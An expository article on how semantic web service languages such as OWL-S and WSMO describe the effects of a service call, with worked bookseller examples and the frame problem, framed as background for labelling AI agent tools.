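# Effect descriptions in semantic web services, and what their history predicts for labelling AI agent tools

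## Web services and how a program can be told what an action does

An effect description is a machine-readable statement of what a program changes in the world when another program calls it. It might state that a card will be charged, that a file will be deleted, or that nothing will change. In the 2000s researchers designed several formal languages for writing such statements about web services, chiefly OWL-S and WSMO. They hoped software would use these statements to find, combine and run services without a programmer. Very few of the companies that ran web services wrote any, and the one standard that followed from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, left effects out. Interest in describing effects returned in the 2020s, when AI models began to call outside programs, or tools, and developers began to mark those tools with short labels such as "read-only"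 or "destructive".

### Web services around 2000

In 2000, most of the web was built for people, who could open a page and read a share price. A program that needed the price had to extract it from the page's layout, and broke when the layout changed. A web service provides the price to programs directly. The W3C document *Web Services Architecture* (Booth, Haas and colleagues, 2004) defined a web service as a software system that lets machines interact over a network through an interface that machines can process. The party that offers the service is the provider, and the program that calls it is the client.

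Web services relied mainly on three specifications, of which SOAP fixed the form of the messages. *Simple Object Access Protocol (SOAP) 1.1* (Box, Ehnebuske and colleagues, 2000) defines a message as an envelope containing an optional header and a body, all written in XML, a text format in which named tags enclose the data. In its example, a client sends the operation name GetLastTradePrice with the ticker symbol DIS, and the service replies with the price 34.5. The specification states that SOAP defines no application semantics of its own, so an envelope can carry any kind of content.

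A client also needs to know which messages a particular service accepts, so the provider published a file describing them in WSDL, the Web Services Description Language. *Web Services Description Language (WSDL) 1.1* (Christensen, Curbera and colleagues, 2001) uses the same share-price service as its example. The file declares that the request contains the ticker symbol as a string and the response contains the price as a floating-point number. It groups the two messages into an operation, specifies that clients call the operation using SOAP, and gives the service's network address. Programming tools could generate the code for the call from such a file, which is a large part of why WSDL caught on.

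Microsoft, IBM and the software company Ariba announced UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration), the directory for web services, in September 2000. In Microsoft's *UDDI* (2000), the company's James Utzschneider divided the directory's contents into white pages (names and contacts), yellow pages (types of business) and green pages (a technical account of how to trade with the company electronically). The green pages were expected to go a long way towards letting a buyer's purchasing software complete a transaction with a seller's software "without any human intervention". According to Microsoft's *UDDI Business Registry Goes Live* (2001), the public registry began full operation in May 2001 with IBM and Microsoft as operators, and the project had grown from 36 companies to more than 260 members.

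The UDDI Business Registry closed in January 2006. OASIS's notice to users, *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, put its size at over 50,000 entries and described its primary goal as proving that the specifications worked, a goal "met and far exceeded". The 2000 announcement had set a much larger goal. Companies kept using UDDI internally, as a feature of commercial software, but there was no longer a public directory in which any program could look for any service.

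Martin, Paolucci and colleagues pointed out in *Bringing Semantics to Web Services* that the UDDI registry also had no language for describing what a service can do. A client could look up the details of a service it already had in mind, but it could not search for a service by the problem it solves, however many entries the registry held.

### What a WSDL file leaves out

Take a bank with two operations, here in a simplified notation:

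```
Withdraw    input: account (string), amount (decimal)    output: balance (decimal)
Deposit     input: account (string), amount (decimal)    output: balance (decimal)
```

A person can tell the two operations apart by their names, but a program in 2001 could not, because it treated each name as a string of characters and the descriptions are otherwise identical. Booth and colleagues used this pair to argue that datatypes cannot capture effects. A client that picks the wrong operation may drain the account. WSDL allows a documentation element almost anywhere in the file, but its content is free text for human readers.

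The bank is the clearest case because the two calls have different effects on the world. In other cases, only the meaning of the data differs. W3C's *Semantic Annotations for WSDL Working Group Charter* gives the example of an operation that takes an amount and returns a tax, both plain numbers. It could compute the tax on a product or a person's income tax. Martin and colleagues imagined two services that each take a region and return a list of wines. One lists the wines produced in the region, and the other lists the wines sold there. Even precisely describing the input as a region and the output as a wine would not distinguish the two services, because they differ in how the output relates to the input.

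These problems occurred in real services as well as invented examples. Martin and colleagues found that every input and output in the WSDL operations of Amazon's public web service had the type "string". All its searches returned the same data structure, which had fields for both authors and directors, so the client had to work out from the filled-in fields whether it had found a book or a film. Programmers could manage because Amazon also published tutorials and sample code, but a program working without a programmer had only the WSDL.

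Booth and colleagues distinguish two contracts. The service description is a contract about the mechanics of the call, covering formats, types, protocols and addresses. The semantics is a contract about the call's purpose and consequences, and it can be oral, implicit, or written in a legal document that is not machine-readable. They thought the boundary could shift, since richer languages would allow more of the semantics to move into the machine-readable description, and more of the work could then be automated.

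### Ontologies and the open-world assumption

The richer languages came from the Semantic Web, a W3C programme for publishing data that programs can interpret. Its base is RDF, the Resource Description Framework, in which every statement has a subject, a predicate and an object. *RDF 1.2 Primer* (Champin and Lindström, 2026) gives the example "Bob is a friend of Alice". Web-style identifiers stand for Bob, Alice and the relation, so publishers who have never met can refer to the same thing by using the same identifier. An ontology is a published vocabulary of classes and relations, with rules that connect them. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the W3C's language for writing stricter ontologies, in which an author can state, for instance, that no person is also a company. Martin and colleagues sketched a tiny ontology of services in which book selling and airline ticketing are both subclasses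 of selling. From this, a program looking for a selling service can conclude that an airline's ticket service qualifies, even though the airline lists it only under airline ticketing.

OWL makes the open-world assumption, which matters a good deal for describing effects. If a company's staff database has no row for Alice, a query treats her as not working there. In OWL, an unstated fact is unknown rather than false, because someone else on the web may have stated it elsewhere or may do so later. This suits a web of partial data from many sources, but it also means that an effect missing from a description may still occur.

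### How AI planning describes an action

AI researchers needed to describe actions to programs long before the web existed. Around 1970, a team at the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described the planner that was to choose Shakey's actions. The planner holds a world model, a set of logical statements such as "the robot is at a" or "box B is at b", and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a model in which the goal is true. It searches without acting in the world, using only its model and a description of each action, called an operator. An operator has a name with parameters, a precondition that must hold in the current model, an add list of statements that become true, and a delete list of statements that can no longer be relied on. For moving the robot from a to y, the add list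 contains "robot at y" and the delete list contains "robot at a".

In the compact notation of later textbooks, with a state *s* as a set of facts, an action *a* is applicable when Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and then

Result(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

Under the formula, every fact in *s* that the delete list does not mention carries over to the new state, with no argument for why it should. Cordell Green, in the same laboratory, had instead written actions as logical axioms and left the planning to a theorem prover. An axiom about where the robot goes implies nothing about the boxes, so Green's system needed another axiom stating that objects stay put when the robot moves, and the prover might have to re-derive a box's position after every step of a plan. Since most actions leave most things alone, such axioms pile up quickly. The problem of how to represent everything that an action does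 not change is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes handled it simply, by naming only the relations that an action affects and assuming that the rest stay as they were.

In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this rule the "STRIPS assumption" and judged it arguably their key technical contribution. They also called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and noted that a satisfactory formal account took years. One problem, which the 1970 note had already addressed, is that inferred facts can become out of date. Suppose the model contains "box 1 is next to box 2", which the planner inferred from the boxes' positions. An action that moves box 1 deletes its old position, and the inferred fact has to go too, though no delete list names it. The remedy was to let delete lists name only basic facts and to tie each inferred fact to the basic facts behind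 it. STRIPS also assumed that only one action happens at a time and that nothing changes except through the plan. These assumptions were tolerable for a robot alone with its boxes, but much less so for a shop that other customers are also using.

### A service that sells a book

A bookseller is the stock example in this literature. Martin and colleagues described Amazon's service as a change of state after which the customer's card has been charged and the book has a new owner. In a version pared down to essentials, the input is the buyer's card details and the output is a receipt. The precondition is that the card is valid. The effects are that the card is charged and that the book changes owner. As a STRIPS operator:

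```
BuyBook(buyer, seller, book, card, price)
    Precondition:   Valid(card)
    Delete list:    Owns(seller, book)
    Add list:       Owns(buyer, book)
                    Charged(card, price)
```

Suppose the current facts are Valid(card7), Owns(Shop, Emma) and Owns(Ana, Bicycle), and Ana buys the novel Emma for 12 euros. The purchase removes Owns(Shop, Emma) and adds Owns(Ana, Emma) and Charged(card7, 12). The card is still valid and Ana still owns the bicycle, because neither list includes those facts.

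The operator leaves out the receipt because a receipt is information returned to the client, while the two lists describe the state of the world. STRIPS had no slot for things learned by acting, since its planner held its whole world model from the start. Clients call web services largely to learn things, so OWL-S, the first of the service languages, has inputs and outputs alongside preconditions and effects. The operator's preconditions are also incomplete. If the shop has sold its last copy, the purchase will fail even if the card is valid. Owns(seller, book) therefore belongs among the preconditions, and a careful author might also add enough credit on the card, but it is not obvious where to stop.

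Suppose that the shop also passes Ana's address to an advertiser, and the operator does not mention this. Under the STRIPS assumption, a client would conclude that it does not happen, because it is on none of the operator's lists. Under OWL's open-world reading, it may or may not happen, and a client that wants to be sure has to find out some other way. The STRIPS assumption was reasonable for people describing a robot that they had built themselves, but it is riskier when a stranger is describing their own service.

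### Finding, composing, warning

A client can use such a description in three ways. The first is to find a service. To make Owns(Ana, Emma) true, Ana's software searches for an operator with a matching add list. The second is to compose services, which means joining several into a sequence that reaches a goal none of them reaches alone. If Ana's card has expired, Valid(card) fails, so the software looks for a service that would make it true, perhaps the bank's renewal service, and calls that one before the shop. The third is to warn the user. Before making a call that will charge Ana's card, the software stops to ask her. The "read-only" and "destructive" labels on AI tools serve this third use.

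The same description of a service's effects can be used to find the service, to combine it with others in a plan, and to warn a user, but each use requires different information. Finding a service requires only its useful effects, which the provider has every reason to list. A plan can fail because an effect was left out, for instance when an earlier call uses up credit that a later one needs. Omissions matter most for warnings, because the missing effect may be the one the user needed to know about, and the provider may prefer not to advertise it. However, a warning can be less detailed, so Ana's software can ask about the money without knowing the book's title.

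Work in the 2000s aimed mainly at finding and composing services. Martin and colleagues organised their case for OWL-S around discovery, composition and enactment (making the call itself). *A Semantic Web Services Architecture*, edited by Burstein and Bussler (2005), is a joint plan by academic and industrial researchers. Its list of functions runs from discovery through contracts and enactment to the management of running services, with security and privacy policies applying across all of them. The list does not include asking a person before a consequential call. The researchers did expect people to stay involved in choosing services for some time, but their reasons were that the criteria for choosing were not yet formal enough, or that there were too few services to make automatic matching worthwhile.

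The W3C's architects, Booth and colleagues, came closer. In addition to the example of the drained bank account, they observed that people do not necessarily trust machines to make decisions that may have significant consequences. They listed this as one of several differences between manual and automatic discovery.

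## OWL-S, 2001 to 2004: preconditions and effects in a service description

OWL-S started in 2001 as DAML-S, named after the DARPA Agent Markup Language, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA funded languages for the Semantic Web. The first white paper, *DAML-S* (2001), describes a service as a web site that does more than provide static information. It also lets a user change something in the world, for instance by buying a product or operating a machine. A description of such a service has to include that change, and WSDL had no place for it.

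The designers hoped software would use the descriptions to find services, call them, combine them, and monitor a call in progress. In 2001, someone buying an airline ticket online had to open a site, fill in a form and click a button. A program could send the same request directly, but a person still had to take part, and the designers meant their markup to remove that need. They listed monitoring as a goal but left it undefined.

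The language later moved onto OWL and became OWL-S. Cover Pages (2004), a news site about markup languages, reported the release of version 1.0 in January 2004. In November 2004, version 1.1 became a W3C member submission, a document that members put forward for discussion. W3C noted that publishing it did not imply endorsement or a commitment of resources.

The submission, *OWL-S* by Martin, Burstein and colleagues (2004), has thirteen authors. David Martin edited it at SRI International, the successor to the institute that built Shakey. Most of the others worked at universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Maryland, Yale, Toronto and Southampton, and one worked at Nokia. Nine organisations submitted it, including France Telecom, Toshiba and NIST, the US standards institute. Microsoft, IBM and Ariba, which had launched UDDI, were not among the submitters or the authors' employers.

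By then only three tasks remained. In automatic discovery, a program looks for a service that meets a client's constraints, such as one that sells airline tickets between two given cities and accepts a particular credit card. In automatic invocation, a program calls a service it was not programmed to call, using only the service's description. In automatic composition, a program takes an objective, such as arranging a conference trip, and selects and combines the services itself. The OWL Services Coalition's *OWL-S*, an earlier white paper for version 1.1, had also listed monitoring, with the example of a user checking that a hotel reservation has gone through, but acknowledged that no version had "ventured into this area". A provider could therefore use OWL-S to state what a call would change, but had no standard vocabulary for reporting progress on that change.

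### Profile, process model and grounding

An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile describes what the service does, for registries and for clients choosing a service. The process model describes how a client uses the service. The grounding gives the message formats and network details needed to call it.

A profile contains the provider's contact details, the service's function, and any other features the provider wants to list, such as an industry category, a response time or a quality rating. A client can also write a profile of the service it wants, and the registry compares the two profiles. Once the client has chosen a service, it no longer needs the profile and works from the process model.

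The process model describes how a client may interact with the service. Its basic unit is the atomic process, in which the client sends one message and receives one in reply. A composite process joins several steps with constructs such as Sequence, If-Then-Else and Repeat-Until, and the client carries it out by sending the messages in turn. Buying from Amazon is composite, since the customer searches, perhaps reads reviews, decides, and then gives a card number and an address. A composite process can have an overall effect, but the client must perform the whole process to achieve it. According to the 2001 white paper, there may be no easy way to compute the preconditions and effects of a composite process from those of its steps. In that case, the provider has to work them out and state them separately.

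The grounding links each atomic process to a WSDL operation, and its inputs and outputs to parts of the WSDL messages. If the service expects a plain string where the OWL-S description has an OWL class, a conversion script in the grounding translates between them. Preconditions and effects have no grounding because nothing in WSDL corresponds to them, as Martin and colleagues noted in their paper on using OWL-S with WSDL. Mistakes about effects are therefore hard to notice. If a provider describes an input wrongly, the first call will probably fail, but calls still go through when an effect is described wrongly because no message depends on it.

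The same paper covers a real service, Amazon's. A tool generated a partial OWL-S description from the WSDL file, and the researchers completed it by hand. They first added the meaning of each input, with scripts to convert it into Amazon's strings, and then arranged the operations into sensible sequences, such as logging in before searching and searching before adding to the cart. Neither step dealt with effects. Amazon's service, the literature's stock example of one that charges a card, gave them little reason to describe effects, because a program could only fill a shopping cart and the customer then completed the purchase in a browser.

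### Inputs, outputs, preconditions and results

Four properties make up the functional description. The provider uses hasInput and hasOutput for the information that goes in and comes out, hasPrecondition for what must be true beforehand, and hasResult for what happens afterward, including the effects. The process model contains the entries, and the profile normally points to them.

Every input and output has a type, usually an OWL class. A reasoner, which is a program that draws conclusions from an ontology, can therefore check whether one service's output can be used as another's input, which requires the output's class to be the same as the input's class or a subclass of it.

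It took the authors some time to separate outputs from effects. In 2001 they described a book sale in which the buyer's ownership of the book counted as an output, and only the book's journey from the warehouse to the buyer's house counted as an effect. In the 2004 submission the output is a receipt, and ownership and delivery are both effects. (WSMO, a European alternative to OWL-S, has separate slots for conditions on information and conditions on the world, both before and after the call.)

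A precondition is a condition on the world, so the card must actually be valid, whatever the client believes or a database lists. If a precondition is false, OWL-S does not define what happens when the client calls the service. The client might get an error message or lose its money, and the description would be correct in either case.

### Conditional results

If a purchase fails, a description that lists "the buyer owns the book" as an unconditional effect is false. DAML-S and OWL-S 1.0 let a provider attach a condition to an output or an effect, but they did not define how to write the condition. In September 2003 an early user, charlie (2003), asked a W3C mailing list how to describe a service whose output and effect depend on whether a condition holds. Drew McDermott of Yale, one of the OWL-S authors, later worked through a similar case for another user in *Re: IF-THEN-ELSE statement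 and conditions in OWL-S*. He sketched a step that checks a credit card, with the effect that the card is good if the service returns true and bad if it returns false. The sketch relied on a property that McDermott admitted he had just made up.

Version 1.1 introduced a class for this, called the result. According to DAML's *OWL-S Release Status*, a result bundles a condition with an output and an effect. The release also retired the property that tied effects directly to the process, and the name hasEffect now refers to a property of the result. Bundling puts the receipt and the transfer of the book under one condition. When each had its own, a provider could by mistake describe a sale that produced a receipt without transferring the book.

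A result has four parts. inCondition gives the condition under which this result, and not another, occurs. withOutput gives the output values in that case, and hasEffect gives the changes in the world. The fourth part declares result variables, which get their values when a program evaluates the condition. The output and the effect can then use these variables, which exist only within their own result.

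Here is the bookseller as an OWL-S atomic process, in simplified notation. Every atomic process has two participants, TheClient and TheServer.

```
Atomic process BuyBook
    hasInput          ?book (Book), ?card (CreditCard), ?price (Euros)
    hasOutput         ?reply (Message)
    hasPrecondition   valid(?card)

    hasResult: sold
        result variable   ?credit (Euros)
        inCondition       credit-left(?card, ?credit) and ?credit >= ?price
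        withOutput        ?reply = receipt
        hasEffect         owns(TheClient, ?book)
                          and not owns(TheServer, ?book)
                          and charged(?card, ?price)

    hasResult: declined
        result variable   ?credit (Euros)
        inCondition       credit-left(?card, ?credit) and ?credit < ?price
        withOutput        ?reply = notice that the card was declined
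```

Suppose Ana orders a copy of *Emma* for 12 euros and has 50 euros of credit left on her card. The variable ?credit takes the value 50, so the condition of the first result holds. Her card is charged, and she gets the book and the receipt. With 5 euros left, the condition of the second result holds, and she gets only the notice. Neither result covers a shop that has run out of copies, so a careful provider would add a third.

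The provider also has to decide which obstacles to treat as preconditions and which to treat as conditions of a result. In the example, too little credit leads to a declared outcome, but an expired card makes the precondition false, and the description then doesn't specify what will happen. *OWL-S Surface Syntax, Version 0.4*, which presents a shorter notation for process models, treats both obstacles as conditions of a result in one of its illustrations, so an expired card and a card over its limit both lead to a failure message. This gives the client a declared outcome in either case, but the provider has to write more.

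Ana's software usually has no access to her card's remaining credit, so it cannot determine before the call which result will occur. To warn her, a program would have to consider all the listed results and report that the call may charge her card.

### Formulas that RDF programs skip

The conditions and effects in the example are logical formulas, which are hard to express in RDF. A program that reads an RDF document takes each statement as a claim by the publisher. If the bookseller wrote owns(TheClient, ?book) as an ordinary RDF statement, a program would read it as a fact about the present, when the bookseller means only that it will be true after a successful sale. Names in RDF are also global, so the bookseller can't specify that ?book in one formula is unrelated to a ?book elsewhere.

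The authors' solution was to store each formula as a literal, which is RDF's term for a piece of text or XML that programs carry along without interpreting. In the submission's style, the precondition looks roughly like this:

```
<hasPrecondition>
  <expr:KIF-Expression>
    <expr:expressionBody> (valid ?card) </expr:expressionBody>
  </expr:KIF-Expression>
</hasPrecondition>
```

A provider could write preconditions and effects in KIF (Knowledge Interchange Format), a text notation for logic, or in PDDL, the standard language of AI planning. Two other options, SWRL and DRS, are written in XML. SWRL is a rule language that extends OWL, and DRS encodes logical formulas in RDF. Each expression carries the name of its language. A general RDF parser ignores the formula, but software written for OWL-S extracts it, replaces the variables with their values, and then interprets it.

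Martin and colleagues conceded in the submission that offering many languages for such a crucial job is usually a bad idea. They thought it acceptable here because most differences were superficial and translation was fairly easy. That is plausible for a formula like the one above, but a client still needs software that can read whichever language the provider picked. Version 1.2 added three more languages and let providers leave formulas in the RDF-based languages unquoted.

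OWL-S has one class called Condition and another called Effect, and both are kinds of expression. Because their contents are literals, the authors wrote, "there is no way to declare what this difference is". They kept both names because the distinction is useful to a human reader.

OWL-S was supposed to let programs reason about effects, but it expressed them as formulas that standard OWL reasoners treat as opaque text. A reasoner can work with the types of inputs and outputs, since these are classes in an ontology, but it cannot infer from an effect formula that a service which charges a credit card costs its user money. Early matchmakers, the programs that compare requests with profiles, also made little use of effects. In their 2004 paper on OWL-S and WSDL, Martin and colleagues described several that treated a service as a change of state. These compared outputs and then inputs, which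 describe the information a service returns and takes.

### Problems that early users found

In 2004 a team tried out OWL-S 1.0 by building a prototype software agent meant to arrange trips on its own. The team had to devise workarounds for problems with document validity, profile matching, and process execution.

The submission explains the technical cause of the validity problem. The reasoners of the time needed documents in the variant of OWL called OWL DL, which does not let authors use RDF's built-in lists to model their own subject matter. The control constructs of OWL-S 1.0 depended on those lists, so almost any process with steps in a fixed order fell outside OWL DL. Version 1.1 defined its own list vocabulary, which looks much the same and which the reasoners accept.

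DAML's release notes for OWL-S 1.1 cover several problems of this kind. The maintainers checked all the ontology files with three validators and moved them into OWL DL. They added profile properties that point to OWL classes of services and products, so that a matchmaker can reason over them. For execution, they added a way to declare where each step of a composite process gets its inputs, so a client knows, for example, that the second step needs the output of the first. The notes do not mention the travel agent, so the maintainers may have made these changes in response to its builders or from their own list of unfinished work.

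The OWL-S submission still had gaps. It defines Condition as a kind of logical expression, but its passage on If-Then-Else refers to Condition as a placeholder for further work. In the release notes, the entry for changes in version 1.0 reads "Sorry, this never got filled in". A research group could tolerate such gaps, but a company deciding whether to describe its services in OWL-S would have had reason to wait.

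By 2007 there was a large body of research on OWL-S and many open-source tools for it. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services with OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2007) describes version 1.2, which gave the process model its own presentation syntax so that people no longer had to read it as XML. Better notation could not change how the profile related to the process model.

### Profiles that contradict or omit

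OWL-S does not require the profile and the process model to agree, so a description can be valid even if they contradict each other. The submission gives the extreme example of a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but has the process model of a bookseller. Clients looking for books will never find it, and clients that want to travel will choose it and then have to supply book titles and ISBN numbers.

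The authors pointed out that in such a case the interaction will break at some point. This is true of contradictions about inputs, but a contradiction about effects can go unnoticed. Suppose the bookseller's process model lists the charge to the card and its profile does not. Ana's software picks the shop based on the profile, sends the title and the card number, and gets a receipt without anything breaking. A cautious client could compare the two parts before calling, but OWL-S does not require it to, and a registry that matches on profiles alone would not detect the contradiction.

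Some omissions were deliberate. Martin and colleagues wrote in the submission that a profile should ideally include all the inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects in the process model, to avoid misrepresenting the service. But they called the selection "quite a tricky process", noting that some of these are too general to be worth listing and that the provider should also consider how the registry matches requests.

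Another OWL-S example is a bookseller that lets clients browse its catalogue and buy from it. If the profile mentions both functions, anyone may come to browse, but if it mentions only buying, clients who don't intend to buy will go elsewhere, which may suit the seller. The process model still includes browsing, because a client has to find a book before buying it. Letting the provider leave a function out of the profile is sensible for a shop, but it makes the profile an advertisement, which should not be read as a full account of what will happen.

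The OWL-S designers allowed for dishonest providers, writing that some services may be "unreliable, sluggish, or even malevolent". They suggested that a service publish a quality rating from a recognised system and that the client verify it. A client can check a rating with its issuer, but an effect is harder to check because often only the provider knows what its service does with, say, a customer's address.

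### What a missing effect shows

An OWL-S effect is a formula that will be true after the service has run successfully. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a list of effects does not imply that nothing else will change. For example, one service might look up postal codes and change nothing, while another does the same and also sells a record of each search to an advertiser. If neither description lists any effects, both descriptions are true and a program cannot tell them apart. In *Open World Assumption (OWA)*, a slide from a 2004 talk, Booth made the same point about service descriptions in general, saying that they define the behaviour of the two parties only partially and that either party may do things the description leaves out.

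The declined-card result in the example has no hasEffect line. In OWL-S, this means only that the provider has not stated any change, though most people would conclude that a declined card changes nothing. The shop might still keep the card number, and the bank might record the refused payment.

A planner that converts an OWL-S process into a STRIPS operator adopts the STRIPS assumption that anything not listed as an effect stays unchanged, which the provider never claimed. This risk may be tolerable in planning, since an unlisted effect is often irrelevant to the goal. But a program that relied on the same assumption to issue warnings would present a call as harmless only because its description listed no harm.

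McIlraith (2004), one of the thirteen OWL-S authors, agreed with McDermott in a message that April that they needed some kind of local closed-world assumption to make any headway. Under such an assumption, a program treats unstated facts as false within a limited area, such as the effects of one service, and as unknown elsewhere. McIlraith added that indirect effects complicate this. Suppose an ontology contains the rule that she must be in Toronto on any day she teaches there, and a web service books her a flight from Toronto to San Francisco on one of those days. The direct effect concerns only where she will be. The rule implies that she cannot teach that day, but the airline does not know her timetable and could not have listed this among the effects of a booking. Even a provider that describes its own service completely and honestly can therefore leave out the consequence that matters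 most to a particular user.

A provider can state that something will not happen if the formula language has negation, as KIF does. For example, the bookseller could state that it will not pass on the buyer's address. But the bookseller could never list everything it does not do. This is the frame problem again, with the provider now writing the axioms. In *The frame problem in Web service specifications*, Baryannis and Plexousakis looked for a concise way to state that nothing changes except what the description mentions. They adapted a solution from research on specifying procedures in ordinary programs and gave an algorithm that applies it to existing OWL-S descriptions.

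An algorithm can add such a statement to any file but cannot determine whether it is true. Only the provider can know that, and the provider would have to be willing to stand by the statement. If the bookseller publishes the statement and then sends Ana's address to an advertiser, it has made a false claim, and she can hold it to that. If the bookseller publishes only the usual list of effects, it has claimed nothing about her address.

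## WSMO and SWSF, 2004 to 2005: other ways to state effects in logic

OWL-S lets each provider choose a logic for its preconditions and effects, and ordinary OWL reasoners skip the resulting formulas. In 2005 two other groups submitted alternatives to W3C, each with its own logic. A mainly European group submitted the Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) in June. A mainly North American group submitted the Semantic Web Services Framework (SWSF) in September. It included David Martin and Sheila McIlraith, who had also worked on OWL-S.

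### Ontologies, web services, goals and mediators

DERI, a research institute with sites in Innsbruck and Galway, submitted *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)* (de Bruijn, Bussler et al., 2005) together with BT, the Open University and the software company SAP. The document specifies a model with four elements. Ontologies supply the vocabulary. Web service descriptions cover what a program can do and how to interact with it. Goals state what a client wants, and mediators resolve mismatches between the other elements.

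In OWL-S, a client writes a profile of the service it would like to find, because there is no separate element for a goal. In WSMO, the client describes the result it wants, in its own vocabulary and without regard to which services exist. The WSMO group accepted that some goals would have no service to meet them.

WSMO gives mediators the same rank as services because clients and providers who write their descriptions separately will use different vocabularies. In workshop slides for the WSMO group, Domingue, Roman and Stollberg put integration costs at 5 to 9 dollars for every dollar spent on programming, and assumed that nearly every connection would need mediation. One kind of mediator translates between two ontologies, and the other three link a goal to a web service, a goal to another goal, or a service to another service.

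Mediators were also meant to spare customers and providers from writing difficult logic. Kifer, Lara and colleagues (2004), in *A Logical Framework for Web Service Discovery*, wrote that even simple logic is beyond most programmers, and that most students struggle to turn plain English statements involving "every" or "if" into database queries. They planned for customers to pick goals from menus, for providers to write fairly simple descriptions, and for a small number of specialist companies to write the mediators, which would contain the difficult logic. A customer could then request a service that books trips from everywhere in Germany to everywhere in Austria by choosing the two countries, and the mediator would handle the logic of "everywhere".

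### One family of languages

WSMO's formulas are written in WSML, the Web Service Modeling Language. De Bruijn, Fensel and colleagues (2005) say in *Web Service Modeling Language (WSML)* that OWL-S was the main reason for creating WSML. OWL-S uses OWL for inputs and outputs, and they thought it unclear how OWL interacts with the languages OWL-S allows for preconditions and effects.

WSML has five variants, of which WSML-Core is the smallest. WSML-DL extends it toward OWL, while WSML-Flight and the larger WSML-Rule extend it toward rule languages and databases. WSML-Full combines them all, but this makes it undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question posed in it. The submission defined only Core, Flight and Rule in detail.

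OWL and WSML can treat missing information differently. Suppose an order names card7 as its means of payment, the vocabulary requires a credit card there, and no one has stated what card7 is. An OWL reasoner concludes that card7 must be a credit card. A WSML author can instead declare the requirement as a constraint, which makes the order faulty, as it would be in a database. WSML also has two kinds of "not". The keyword "neg" requires that the statement be false, while "naf" (negation as failure) requires only that a program cannot derive it.

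One WSML example shows how much this choice can matter. It describes a German office that registers births, with the effect that the child becomes a German citizen. The office assumes that the child is alive, and the formula for this assumption uses "naf" with the date of death. A child who has died therefore counts as alive if no one has recorded the death.

### The capability

Each web service in WSMO has exactly one capability, which states its function through four kinds of axiom:

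- A precondition describes the information space before the call, chiefly what the client sends.
- An assumption describes the state of the world before the call.
- A postcondition describes the information space after the call, chiefly what the service returns.
- An effect describes the state of the world after the call.

The bookseller from the earlier examples could write this capability, here in simplified notation:

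```
capability BuyBook
    sharedVariables   ?buyer, ?book, ?card, ?price, ?before

    precondition      order(?buyer, ?book, ?card)

    assumption        valid(?card) and price(?book, ?price)
                      and balance(?card, ?before) and ?before >= ?price

    postcondition     receipt(?buyer, ?book, ?price)

    effect            owns(?buyer, ?book)
                      and balance(?card, ?before - ?price)
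```

The precondition concerns the order message, and the postcondition concerns the receipt message. The validity of the card and the money on it are facts about the world, so they belong in the assumption. The axioms share variables, so the book Ana orders is also the book she ends up owning.

De Bruijn and colleagues defined what the four axioms mean together in a single formula. For all values of the shared variables *v*₁ to *v*ₙ,

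pre(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) ∧ ass(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) → post(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) ∧ eff(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ).

If the precondition and the assumption are both true, then so are the postcondition and the effect.

### Testing the formula

If Ana's card has expired, the left side of the formula is false, which makes the implication true whatever the right side is. The shop could then charge her 12 euros and send nothing, and its description would still be correct. OWL-S leaves the client in the same position, because it does not define what happens when a precondition is false.

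The *Web Service Modeling Ontology Primer* by Arroyo, Cimpian and colleagues (2005) describes a service that sells tickets for trips starting in Austria. Besides a capability, its WSMO description includes a choreography, which is a set of if-then rules for exchanging messages. Under one rule, the service sends a refusal when the card is invalid. A client can learn from this rule which message to expect, but the provider still makes no commitment about the client's money.

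The formula does not rule out unstated changes either. The right side lists what must be true after the sale but has no clause such as "and nothing else has changed". If the shop passes Ana's address to an advertiser, the receipt is still valid and she still owns the book, so the formula is still true.

A more basic difficulty is that the formula is an ordinary logical statement with no before and after, yet the assumption and the effect are supposed to hold at different moments. For a card with 50 euros on it and a book that costs 12, the formula literally means that if the balance is 50, the balance is 38. If a card can have only one balance, the formula can be true only if no one ever places a valid order with enough money.

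The primer's vocabulary does not restrict a card to one balance. A reasoner given the bookseller's formula with that vocabulary would conclude that a card holding 50 euros also holds 38. Since 38 is enough for another copy, the formula applies again, and the card ends up with balances of 50, 38, 26, 14 and 2 euros at once. The primer's ticket service has the same problem. Its capability uses separate variables for the initial and final balances, which is clear to a human reader, but the formula attaches both to the same card without marking which came first.

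The primer's list of shared variables includes the ticket, which appears only in the postcondition and the effect. Because the formula covers all values of the shared variables, it literally commits the seller to reserving every ticket, though the intent was clearly to reserve one.

The formula also doesn't distinguish conditions on information from conditions on the world. It joins the precondition to the assumption with "and", and the postcondition to the effect in the same way, so moving a condition from the precondition to the assumption, or from the postcondition to the effect, doesn't change the meaning. The examples apply the distinction loosely. The primer puts a card's initial balance in the precondition, as information, but its final balance in the effect, as a fact about the world. In their 2004 paper, Kifer and colleagues, several of whom also wrote WSMO, used only preconditions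 and effects, and put conditions on the input and on the world together.

### A semantics with states

A year later, three members of the WSMO group, Keller, Lausen and Stollberg (2006), gave a better definition in *On the Semantics of Functional Descriptions of Web Services*. They modelled the world as a series of states. Each state specifies every changeable fact, such as each account's balance, and includes the outputs the service has sent so far. A web service is then a function that takes a starting state and an input and returns the sequence of states the call passes through.

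A service satisfies a description if, for every input and every starting state in which the precondition holds, the last state of the sequence makes the postcondition true. Keller and colleagues merged assumptions into preconditions and effects into postconditions. A postcondition can refer to an earlier value by marking it, so the bookseller's effect becomes

balance(*card*) = balance_pre(*card*) − *price*.

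For Ana this gives 38 = 50 − 12, and the contradiction is gone.

Keller and colleagues' main example is a pair of bank transfer services. One transfers any positive amount in any currency. The other accepts only European currencies and amounts up to 10,000 euros, and does nothing with other requests. The paper gives two descriptions, one with these limits in its precondition and one without. The unlimited service satisfies both. The limited service satisfies only the description with the limits, because a request in dollars meets the other description's precondition but the service transfers no money.

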